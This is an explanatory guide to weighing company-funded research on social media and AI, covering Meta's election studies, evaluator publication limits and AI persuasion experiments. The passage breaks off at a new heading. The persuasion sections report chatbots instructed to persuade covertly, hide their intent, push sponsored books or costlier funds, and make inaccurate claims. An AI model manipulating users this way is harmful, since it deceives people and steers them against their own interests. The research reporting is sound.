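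Companies can influence a field's findings by funding scientists whose methods tend to produce favorable results, which philosophers of science call industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the case of drugs for irregular heartbeats, where manufacturers funded scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective. They also cite research showing that studies funded by drug and device makers report higher effectiveness than other studies do. They can show that technology companies fund research, but not how much this funding has changed the findings.

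Disclosure of company funding is patchy. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, yet a search of a large database found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The number of recipients is not directly comparable with the number of papers, since some recipients may have published nothing relevant and others a great deal. Stronger evidence comes from individual cases in which authors named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute this to lax habits in the field rather than an intention to deceive.

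Some of the same researchers later examined industry influence more systematically in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a January 2026 preprint. They found that about half of the social media papers in leading journals had ties to industry that could have been disclosed, such as past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were not. Undisclosed ties were also common among the reviewers and editors who handled the papers. Research with industry ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. That pattern fits industrial selection, but it could also arise if researchers already interested in other subjects found it easier to work with companies.

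Readers assessing a paper should look up its authors' past grants and employers, since the declaration of interests may leave them out. A tie to a company is a reason to check the design more closely, but readers can't infer from it whether the result is wrong, or in which direction.

### The 2020 election studies

Independent researchers often cannot study a platform without the company's help, which lets the company set terms. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X (formerly Twitter) told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in an earlier Facebook program, Social Science One, waited almost two years for data. They learned only after publishing several papers that a large share of users was missing from it. Nothing suggests that Facebook omitted those users on purpose, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

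Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election was much more ambitious. It produced randomized experiments on Facebook and Instagram users, including the deactivation study by Allcott and colleagues. Two academics who already had ties to Meta led the outside team. They chose its other members, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One. Every experimental design needed Meta's approval.

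Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed the project as an outside observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission". The academics could reach their own conclusions, but only on questions Meta had agreed to and with data Meta supplied. Wagner considered the research rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model for later projects.

In the academic authors' defense, Meta did not pay them, and they had the final say over the papers' content, so the company could not veto an unwelcome conclusion. They also preregistered their analyses, which the project cited as assurance that it "didn't hide any of the results". Nobody could have run these experiments without Meta's cooperation.

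These safeguards did not cover what Meta did to its own platforms. During the study, it ran the 63 undisclosed measures against harmful content mentioned in the first section. One experiment compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological feed. If the measures reduced harmful content more in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, the experiment would make the algorithm look less harmful than it is in ordinary months. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. The comparison still provides evidence about the algorithm as it was that autumn, and Meta had an obvious reason to limit harmful content before an election. But readers needed to know about the measures before applying the results to any other period.

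#### The effect on votes

Whether one disputed result from the project counts as statistically significant depends on the standard used. People who left Facebook before the election reported fewer votes for Donald Trump, a difference that Bak-Coleman and colleagues put at 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, which would normally count as significant. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, so they corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The corrected figure, called a q-value, was 0.076.

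A q-value estimates the share of false findings among all results at least that strong. This result had a q-value of about 7.6%, above the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they judged the effect non-significant. The correction for multiple tests raised the p-value about fivefold, roughly as much as it would raise the smallest of five p-values.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's researchers have used looser standards for favorable findings. One paper on Facebook's benefits for well-being used a significance threshold of p < 0.10, and papers on voter turnout used the usual 5% threshold without the stricter correction. The effect of leaving Facebook on how people voted would be statistically significant by either standard.

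The inconsistency is real, but it may not reflect a strategy. The well-being and turnout papers date from 2010 and 2012, when few social scientists corrected for multiple tests. The election team's correction was good practice, and dropping it after seeing the result would have been worse. Readers would do best to apply one standard to all of these papers, which weakens both the old evidence of benefits and the new evidence of an effect on votes. A non-significant result also doesn't mean that there was no effect. A p-value of 0.015 on one of many outcomes is a good reason to run the experiment again, which only Meta can make easy.

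### Preregistration when the company sees the data first

Preregistration commits researchers to an analysis in advance and leaves a public record of the study even if it is never published. Both protections depend on nobody having seen the results before the researchers register the plan, but a company that already holds the data can check the results first without its academic partners knowing.

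Suppose a feature causes harm that a three-month study would have an 80% chance of detecting, and a one-week study a 20% chance. A company that has privately tried both can suggest the one-week study to its academic partners. If the academics act in good faith, preregister the study and follow the plan exactly, they still have an 80% chance of reporting no significant effect, without anyone having broken a rule.

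Deviations from the preregistered plan can also give a company room to influence what gets published. One of the 2020 election papers disclosed about three dozen. Many deviations are sensible, because plans usually need to change once researchers have real data. But even when changes are disclosed, readers have to judge each one on its merits, much as they would without a preregistration.

Registered reports offer more protection. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so neither the journal nor the company can drop the paper because of the result. Meta is using this format with the Center for Open Science, which arranges for four academic laboratories to receive data about teenage users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company could, in principle, analyze its data before deciding whether to take part, though they have no evidence that Meta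 did. More concretely, they object that the laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, so the studies cannot test whether particular kinds of content do harm.

Readers of a study that uses company data should ask who prepared the data and whether anyone at the company had seen the outcomes before the registration date. Preregistration is most valuable when the outcomes don't exist yet, or when someone other than the company collects them.

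### The MIT and OpenAI trial

AI developers have begun to run joint studies with outside researchers. In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI released *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 participants. Several of the paper's authors were OpenAI employees. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

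The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones. Heavy use correlated with worse outcomes. This finding attracted the most attention but is the least secure, because the researchers did not assign how much each person used the chatbot.

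The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare one way of using ChatGPT with another but cannot show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI has the most at stake in that question, but there is no evidence that the company steered the researchers away from it, and comparing versions of a chatbot is a reasonable aim for a study. The published results were also unflattering, which counts against the idea that OpenAI allowed only good news to appear. Still, the trial is not evidence that chatbots are harmless or that they cause loneliness.

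### Limits on outside evaluators and staff at AI companies

AI companies also invite outside organizations to evaluate their models, mainly for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that these evaluators could publish their main findings unedited, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But in an October Reuters report, two people who knew about the companies' talks with evaluators said that until at least October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). One of them added that by October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

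Both companies were worried about trade secrets, especially where evaluators work inside the company and might later work for a competitor. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It reserves the right to check and approve what new firms write until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

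If a company can only remove secret details from a report, and the evaluator says how much is missing, the published conclusions can still be unfavorable. If the company can refuse to approve a report, the published reports are a selected sample, even if the methods were independent. Reuters relied on two unnamed people while the talks were still going on, so its report shows what the companies sought rather than what the final contracts allow. Anyone citing an outside evaluation should find out which terms applied to it.

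Company researchers have fewer protections than outside evaluators. In December 2025, Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months, partly because the company had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues as he left that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired its first chief economist and broadened the team's work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message after Cunningham left that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish more economic research while becoming more selective about its content.

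## Putting persuasion studies through the same checks

Published experiments on AI persuasion provide far more detail than most company claims, so their weaknesses are easier to find. Readers can ask the same questions of both: who took part, what the comparison was, what the researchers measured and what they may have left out.

Of the main experiments, only the study of 76,977 British adults by Hackenburg and colleagues has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal (*Science*, 2025). The others are preprints or working papers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le) compares AI models with campaign advertising. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests a chatbot that promoted sponsored books, and *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, University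 of Bayreuth, 2026) tests one that recommended investment funds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The petition experiments from the first section are also reported in a preprint.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect of AI | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
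| Hackenburg and colleagues, political opinions | 76,977 UK adults | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on an agreement scale, on average | Immediately; after a month for one model |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, US policies | 19,145 people | Unrelated video or blank page | In the first experiment, 20.3 points more supported one policy and 13.6 more opposed another | Immediately |
| Salvi and colleagues, books | 2,012 US ebook readers | Ordinary search | 38.8 points more chose a sponsored book | Same session |
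| Greubel and colleagues, funds | Online participants | No advice | 23.6 points more or 29.3 fewer chose the better fund, depending on which one the chatbot promoted | Same session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 UK adults | Neutral AI conversation | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signed | Same session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | 6,923 people | Neutral AI conversation | 12.9 points on an agreement scale, among people surveyed again later | Immediately; 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

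The results in the table can't be ranked because their units differ. Chen, Kalla and Le also used an agreement scale, but they counted any support for a policy as a yes and everything else as a no. Their 20.3 points therefore means that about 20 more people in every hundred supported the policy.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to find out which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and varied the models' training, their instructions and the information they received about each participant.

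Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the gain the researchers predicted from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. For their own post-training, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available Llama models, but only 0.6 points for models that companies had already post-trained.

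Personalization mattered much less, adding 0.4 points on average. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also learned from details such as age and party.

Giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The paper's abstract reports the 2.3-point gain from the best instructions as 27%, so academics also sometimes choose the unit that makes an effect look bigger.

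The extra facts were less reliable. Fact-checkers and an AI model rated 81% of all claims accurate, but the share fell from 78% to 62% for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o when it was told to use information. The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be with every setting chosen for maximum effect. The estimate was 15.9 points, with 30% of the chatbot's claims inaccurate. Picking the best of many conditions usually overstates the effect, a problem known as the winner's curse, so they chose the settings using one part of the data and measured the effect in another. A company could do the same before announcing its best result.

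One important finding, that instructing models to provide information makes them more persuasive, did not hold up when Chen, Kalla and Le tested the same instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction slightly increased the effect of Claude and Grok models, but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They tested only two issues, so this doesn't overturn the result from 707 issues, but it does suggest that the best strategy depends on the model. The disagreement came to light because the first team had published the instruction's exact wording.

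### Comparison with campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that AI models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Their research covers seven models and 19,145 people, but their direct evidence for this conclusion is narrower. In August 2025, they randomly assigned some participants to watch a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and others to discuss the issue with one of four chatbots. The video increased support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3.

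The researchers had planned the same comparison for an increase in the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video ad with a blank page. They moved those participants into the placebo group and used an earlier study's estimate of the ad's effect instead. That estimate was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. In November, they tested newer models without showing anyone an ad.

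The only randomized comparison with an ad covers four models, one policy and one side of the argument. The difference is too large to be chance, but the chatbots also had more of people's attention. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI. An advertiser deciding how to spend money would want to know how many people would sit through the ad and how many would sit through the conversation.

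### Sponsored books and a persuading chatbot

Salvi and colleagues asked people to choose an ebook from a catalog of about 5,500 titles. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. In the group that used an ordinary search page listing sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. In the group that used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

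This comparison changes two things at once, because the second group used a chatbot instead of a search page and that chatbot was instructed to persuade them. A third group helps separate the two effects because it used a chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In that group, 26.8% chose a sponsored book. That is 4.4 points more than with search, a difference that could easily be chance, while the instruction to persuade added another 34.4 points. The experiment is strong evidence about chatbots that companies have told to sell, but very little evidence that chatbots in general steer shoppers.

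Only 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and most of those correctly identified the books it had promoted. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share reporting bias fell to 14.6%. This also made the chatbot less effective, with 40.7% choosing a sponsored book.

#### Labels and warnings

In a further group, participants saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books. Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 points from the unlabelled version was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, and the researchers had planned their sample to detect differences of roughly 10 points. They also ran the labelled version in February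 2026 and the unlabelled one in January, so random assignment doesn't fully protect this comparison. Still, the data show that most of the chatbot's influence remained when the books were labelled.

Other kinds of warning may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 people, in which short warnings reduced the effect of AI persuasion by 48%. By comparison, the label on sponsored books reduced the effect of the instruction to persuade by about 17% (5.7 of 34.4 points). The subjects and warnings were so different that these results alone can't show why one did better.

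### Investment funds with a right answer

A sponsored book may be just as good as any other, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a choice with a right answer. Participants picked one of two virtual funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. If someone invests an amount x in every period, and a fund takes a fee β from each purchase and a share α of the final value, the investor ends up with

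(x − β)(1 − α) × growth of the index.

Suppose someone invests $40 a month in one of two funds with the same growth, so only the fees matter. Fund A charges $1 per purchase and 10% at the end, and Fund B charges $2 per purchase and 5% at the end. Before growth, Fund A leaves 39 × 0.90 = $35.10 of each payment and Fund B leaves 38 × 0.95 = $36.10. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so Fund B is better whatever the market does, but most people would need to do the calculation to see it.

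A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted one of the funds, chosen at random. When it promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing that fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people who received no advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share choosing the better fund was 29.3 points lower. Changing only which fund the chatbot promoted therefore moved that share by about 53 points. When the researchers presented the chatbot to some participants as belonging to a bank with a financial interest in the choice, its influence was no weaker. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, but by 9.9 points less than the bank's chatbot when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points less when promoting the worse one.

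The AI advice clearly left people worse off by their own standards. But the funds were imaginary, and participants had no bank statement, relative or comparison site to consult.

### Attitudes and actions

Most persuasion studies measure people's stated opinions, which are a proxy for what they will do. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both how much each version of the AI changed support for a petition and how much it changed the share of people who signed. Versions that did better on one measure were not reliably better on the other. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

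Correlations from so few points are very uncertain. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. The individual strategies provide better evidence. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of the eight ways to get a signature, raising signing by 16.2 points. The most effective approach, letting the model combine all the strategies, raised it by 23.7 points.

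An analysis that the researchers describe as exploratory suggests a reason. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A chatbot can therefore get someone to act without changing their mind, and a study that measured only opinions would miss that effect.

The signatures are a fairly secure measure. In the first experiment, the researchers lost or excluded 412 of 8,412 people after assigning them to groups. If the losses were equally common in both groups, the effect would still be about 7 points even if every missing person in the control group would have signed and nobody missing from the treatment group would have.

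The experiments with expert persuaders also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers were typing, which may not be how they work best.

People in a study can take a real action without being strongly committed to it. After choosing a book, participants in the shopping experiment could swap it for $1. Between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. The persuading chatbot did not make people significantly more or less likely to keep their book. So 61.2% is the share who picked a sponsored book when it cost them nothing, and it is unknown how many would have paid for one.

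### Who took part, and for how long

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were volunteers from online survey services, and the researchers often narrowed the group further. Salvi and colleagues screened out about 65% of respondents for not regularly reading ebooks. That makes sense for a study about choosing ebooks, but a reader would question the same restriction if a shop tested its assistant only on keen customers. In the 2025 study, participants had to pass a short writing test before they could talk with the AI.

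Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this objection by reweighting their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. Earlier research also suggests that messages which work well on paid participants tend to work well on representative samples. This evidence supports comparisons between chatbots more than it supports estimates of the exact size of an effect.

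Attention is harder to correct for, because reweighting cannot show what people would do if nobody paid them to take part. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two turns and keep their fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven. They evidently found it interesting enough to continue, but they had already set aside time for a study. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage may therefore depend on people being willing to read a lot of text.

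People who answer the same questions immediately before and after a conversation may also guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. The long follow-up suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since people who were only being polite would have little reason to keep reporting the new opinion months later. But among the 2,782 people surveyed again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Most of the other experiments measured only immediate effects, so their results may not apply to an election or a purchase weeks later.

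The models also change faster than researchers can publish. Chen, Kalla and Le used the newest models available to them in August 2025, but companies released replacements before the team had finished. The team ran a second experiment in November, but at least one newer Claude model had come out by March 2026, the date on the paper. Companies have an advantage because they can test a product on the day they release it.

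### What may have gone unreported

Selective publication greatly exaggerated the average effect in academic nudge research, so it could also have exaggerated the effect of AI persuasion. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a peer-reviewed article in Scientific Reports, looked for signs of selective publication. It combines 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of AI, effectively zero.

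*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint by Hölbling and colleagues, reports two tests for publication bias. Egger's test checks whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones, which can happen if small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. It found such a pattern (p = 0.018), and the appendix points to one small study of personalized messages with an unusually large effect. Trim-and-fill estimates how many missing studies would make the results symmetrical, and it found none. Hölbling and colleagues judged the risk of publication bias to be low, but 12 estimates are too few for either test to be very informative. They also left out four papers because they could not get the necessary statistics from the researchers who wrote them.

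The result is also limited because it compares AI with humans. A journal might be as keen to publish "humans beat AI" as the reverse, so the effects of missing studies could cancel out. Journals could still overstate AI's effect compared with no persuasion, which is the figure people usually quote. The review also stopped collecting studies in May 2025, and most of its estimates came from GPT-3 and GPT-4 models. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points.

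For the largest experiments, a simple calculation is more reassuring than either test. The chatbots' 20.3-point effect on support for immigrants' tuition rights had a standard error of 0.9, so it was more than 22 standard errors from zero. Almost any repetition of the experiment would have been statistically significant, so the estimate is likely to be inflated very little by the winner's curse.

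But selection can enter earlier, when researchers decide what to test. In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions by 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one. A team that tested only arguments for policies would therefore report more than twice the effect of a team that tested only arguments against them, even if both reported all their results. Preregistration wouldn't prevent this, because researchers choose what to test before they register their plan.

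Academics can also have reasons to prefer a large result. Several researchers in the 2025 study worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, and the philanthropy Coefficient Giving paid for Chen, Kalla and Le's work. Neither organization sells chatbots, but a study that finds a serious risk attracts more attention than one that finds nothing. The researchers published enough for others to check their work, but the 2025 team withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy, the same reason companies give for withholding user records.

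### What a model can do and what a product does

In all the main experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. In the petition experiments, they also told it not to reveal that it was trying to. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do if a campaign, a shop or a fraudster uses it for persuasion. An A/B test of normal use instead measures how much people's behavior changes when a company gives them a particular product with its usual instructions.

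In the shopping experiment, the neutral chatbot used the same models and catalog as the persuading chatbot but had no instruction to sell. Its effect was not clearly different from that of a search page. The 61.2% figure comes from the persuading chatbot, so it does not apply to a shop with a neutral assistant.

Models can also use persuasive language without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on subjects such as mental health and marketing, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 AI replies examined, compared with 63% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. But its list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, which are hard to avoid when giving advice. Software also played the part of the users, so the study provides no evidence on whether the replies changed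 anybody's mind.

Even a product designed to persuade will reach only some people. Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as on how much it moves each one. If 5% of a shop's customers used an assistant with the full 34.4-point effect from the shopping experiment, the share of all customers choosing a sponsored book would rise by 1.7 points.

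The experiment could also understate what a real product would do. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a shop could promote books that suited each customer. A single session also cannot show whether users would come to trust an assistant over many visits or become more suspicious of it.

There is a strong case that a well-run company test is better evidence about normal use than any of these experiments. It includes people who ignore the assistant or close it after one message. Customers spend their own money, and other shops, friends and advertisements compete for their attention as usual. A company can also follow everyone's purchases for months, while Hackenburg and colleagues lost about 30% of the people they tried to survey again about their opinions. Outside researchers can imitate some of these conditions, but only the company can randomly withhold the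 product from its real users.

A test that compares only versions of a product, like the MIT and OpenAI trial, cannot show the effect of the product itself. The persuasion studies compare AI with a neutral conversation, a search page or no advice, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether AI influences anyone. To answer that question, a company needs a holdout group without access to the assistant.

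A company's result also applies only to the instructions its product had during the test. A shop with a neutral assistant could honestly report that the assistant has no effect on sales of sponsored books, then tell it to promote them a week later. Anyone relying on the test should ask what the instructions were and whether the company has changed them since.

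## Deciding how much weight each result gets

Averaging a company's figure with a published one on the same subject makes sense only if both estimate the same thing. Suppose a shop finds that offering its assistant raised the share of all customers who bought a sponsored book by 1 percentage point, while a laboratory study finds a rise of 34 points among people who talked with a chatbot instructed to sell. The average, 17.5 points, is not the effect of either chatbot on any group. It is better to report the two results side by side and explain what each one covers.

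A reader can check whether two results can be averaged by comparing them on the six parts of a testable claim (population, treatment, comparison, outcome, time window and size). If the results differ only in units, a reader who knows the baseline can convert a lift into percentage points. If the treatment, comparison or outcome differs, no conversion will make the results comparable. Smaller differences, such as a test in Canada and a study in the United States, don't rule out an average, but they make it less certain.

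### Precision and the bias allowance

Suppose a company reports that its assistant raised the purchase rate by 5 points, with a standard error of 0.5. An outside study of the same assistant finds 1 point, with a standard error of 1.5. The usual way to combine them is to weight each result by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. The company's weight is 1/0.5² = 4 and the outside study's is 1/1.5² ≈ 0.44, so the average is

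(4 × 5 + 0.44 × 1) / (4 + 0.44) ≈ 4.6.

The company's result gets 90% of the weight, which would be right if chance were the only source of error, but that is unlikely here. The standard error of the difference between the two results is √(0.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.6, so chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more only about 1% of the time. Something else probably separates them, such as self-selection, a favorable metric or omitted tests.

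A bias allowance is extra uncertainty added to a result for errors that a larger sample would not remove. Each result is the true effect plus a chance error plus a bias. If the chance error and the bias are unrelated, their variances add up, and the weight becomes

weight = 1 / (standard error² + bias variance).

The bias variance is the square of the bias standard deviation, which is roughly how far off the reader expects the result to be for reasons other than chance. If the reader allows 3 points for the company and 1 for the outside study, the weights are 1/(0.25 + 9) ≈ 0.108 and 1/(2.25 + 1) ≈ 0.308. The average is now

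(0.108 × 5 + 0.308 × 1) / (0.108 + 0.308) ≈ 2.0.

The uncertainty grows too. The 95% interval was 3.7 to 5.5 with precision alone, and is now about −1 to 5.

This calculation assumes the company's bias is equally likely to go in either direction. A reader who expects the figure to be too high, perhaps because of the winner's curse, should also subtract the expected excess. If company figures of this kind are typically 2 points too high, the 5 becomes a 3 and the average falls to 1.5.

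A bigger company test would hardly change the result. With a hundred times as many users, the company's standard error would be 0.05, and weighting by precision alone would give its test 99.9% of the weight. With the allowance for bias, the average would move only from 2.04 to 2.06, because the possible bias of 3 points is much larger than the chance error. Making the outside study four times as large would move the average from 2.0 to 1.6.

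The allowance itself matters much more. The table keeps the outside study's allowance at 1 point and varies the company's.

| Company's bias standard deviation | Company's share of the weight | Average | Average if the company figure runs 2 points high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 72% | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 26% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 11% | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Reasonable people could choose different rows, so publishing the whole table is more honest than publishing one number from it. Often the choice won't matter. If any gain above 1 point covers the assistant's cost, every average in the table favors keeping it, although the wide intervals leave some risk. If it needs a gain of 3 points, the decision depends on the allowance, so the two sides should debate that.

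The formula also assumes that the two biases are unrelated. If both results come from the same faulty sales records, they share an error that averaging won't remove.

### Setting the allowance

The best guide is how far similar figures have missed in the past. Suppose a reader finds five earlier claims by companies that someone later checked with a reliable experiment, and the claims differed from the experiments by +6, −2, +3, 0 and +3 points. The average difference is 2 points, which is the amount to subtract. The standard deviation is about 3, which is the bias allowance. (Strictly, the reader should first remove the part of the spread that comes from chance error in the tests.)

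With only five comparisons, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from just under 2 to nearly 9, assuming the differences follow a bell curve. The checked claims may also be unusual, because people tend to check claims they already doubt.

Few real comparisons exist. The link that Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw between industry funding and favorable results in medicine suggests which way the bias runs but not how large it is, and drug trials are very different from tests of shopping assistants. Tests with a known answer are more informative. In one, Amazon researchers measured the effects of customer actions on dates when the actions had not happened, so the correct answer was zero. Effects reported in published research also need to be discounted, since the average nudge in academic journals had about six times the effect of the average nudge in two government units' complete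 records.

The allowance is therefore a judgment, and a reader can easily adjust it to get a preferred answer. One safeguard is to write the allowance down before seeing the company's result. Another is to ask someone who prefers the opposite answer to propose an allowance, then check whether using it changes the conclusion.

### The value of shoppers sent by ChatGPT

In August 2024, ChatGPT began linking to online shops when users showed an interest in buying something. In March 2025, Adobe, whose analytics software tracks visits to shopping sites, reported that visitors from AI services were 9% less likely to buy than other visitors. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026), a study of 973 online shops published in *Marketing Science*, cites that figure.

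Kaiser and Schulze compared online shop visitors who came from ChatGPT with those from eight other sources over the six months to August 2025, adjusting for the website, the device and the month. Compared with ChatGPT visitors, those from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy, those from affiliate links (which earn the referring site a commission) were 86% more likely, and those from paid social media ads were 53% less likely.

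Adobe compared AI visitors with all other visitors combined. The study's closest equivalent is its unadjusted totals, in which 1.07% of visits from ChatGPT led to a purchase, 31% below the 1.54% for all visits. From February to April 2025, around the time Adobe published its figure, the gap was about 40%. Both sources show a lower purchase rate for AI visitors, but the size of the gap differs.

The disagreement more likely comes from the mix of websites than from other AI services, since ChatGPT accounted for over 90% of the AI traffic that Kaiser and Schulze observed. Adobe covered US retailers, while the study covered shops on every continent, in categories including fashion and vehicles. Because Adobe's figure has no standard error and the two figures come from different sites, it is better to report them side by side than to average them.

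Other companies' figures point in the opposite direction. Kaiser and Schulze cite ThoughtMetric, which reported purchase rates on 100 websites of 6.7% for visitors from AI services and 3.9% for visitors from unpaid search. Seer Interactive reported 15.9% and 1.8%, but from a single website. Both could be accurate. Kaiser and Schulze also found that on sites selling complex products, visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than visitors from unpaid search. But Seer's ratio is about five times ThoughtMetric's, so either one needs a very wide margin of error as an estimate for a typical shop.

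The study's comparison with unpaid search is not very robust either. The difference lost statistical significance in five of the alternative analyses, and in a sixth it changed direction but was not significant. The comparison with social media ads held up in all of them.

None of these figures is a treatment effect, because nobody randomly assigned shoppers to use ChatGPT. The study credited each sale to the last link the customer clicked. Someone who chose a coffee machine with ChatGPT's help and then found the shop through Google would count as a search customer, so the method understates ChatGPT's contribution to such sales.

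The study is not fully independent of industry because Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, the market research company that supplied the data, though he and Schulze state that the company had no role in the design or interpretation. The study still deserves more weight than Adobe's percentage because it reports the number of visits and sales, treats each route separately and shows how the results change under other assumptions.

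That result applies to mid-2025. The share of ChatGPT visits that led to a purchase rose from 0.76% in the first six months of the data to 1.14% in the last three, and AI companies have since added checkout to their chatbots. A retailer deciding what to do now would learn more from its own recent records.

### Google's AI Overviews and clicks

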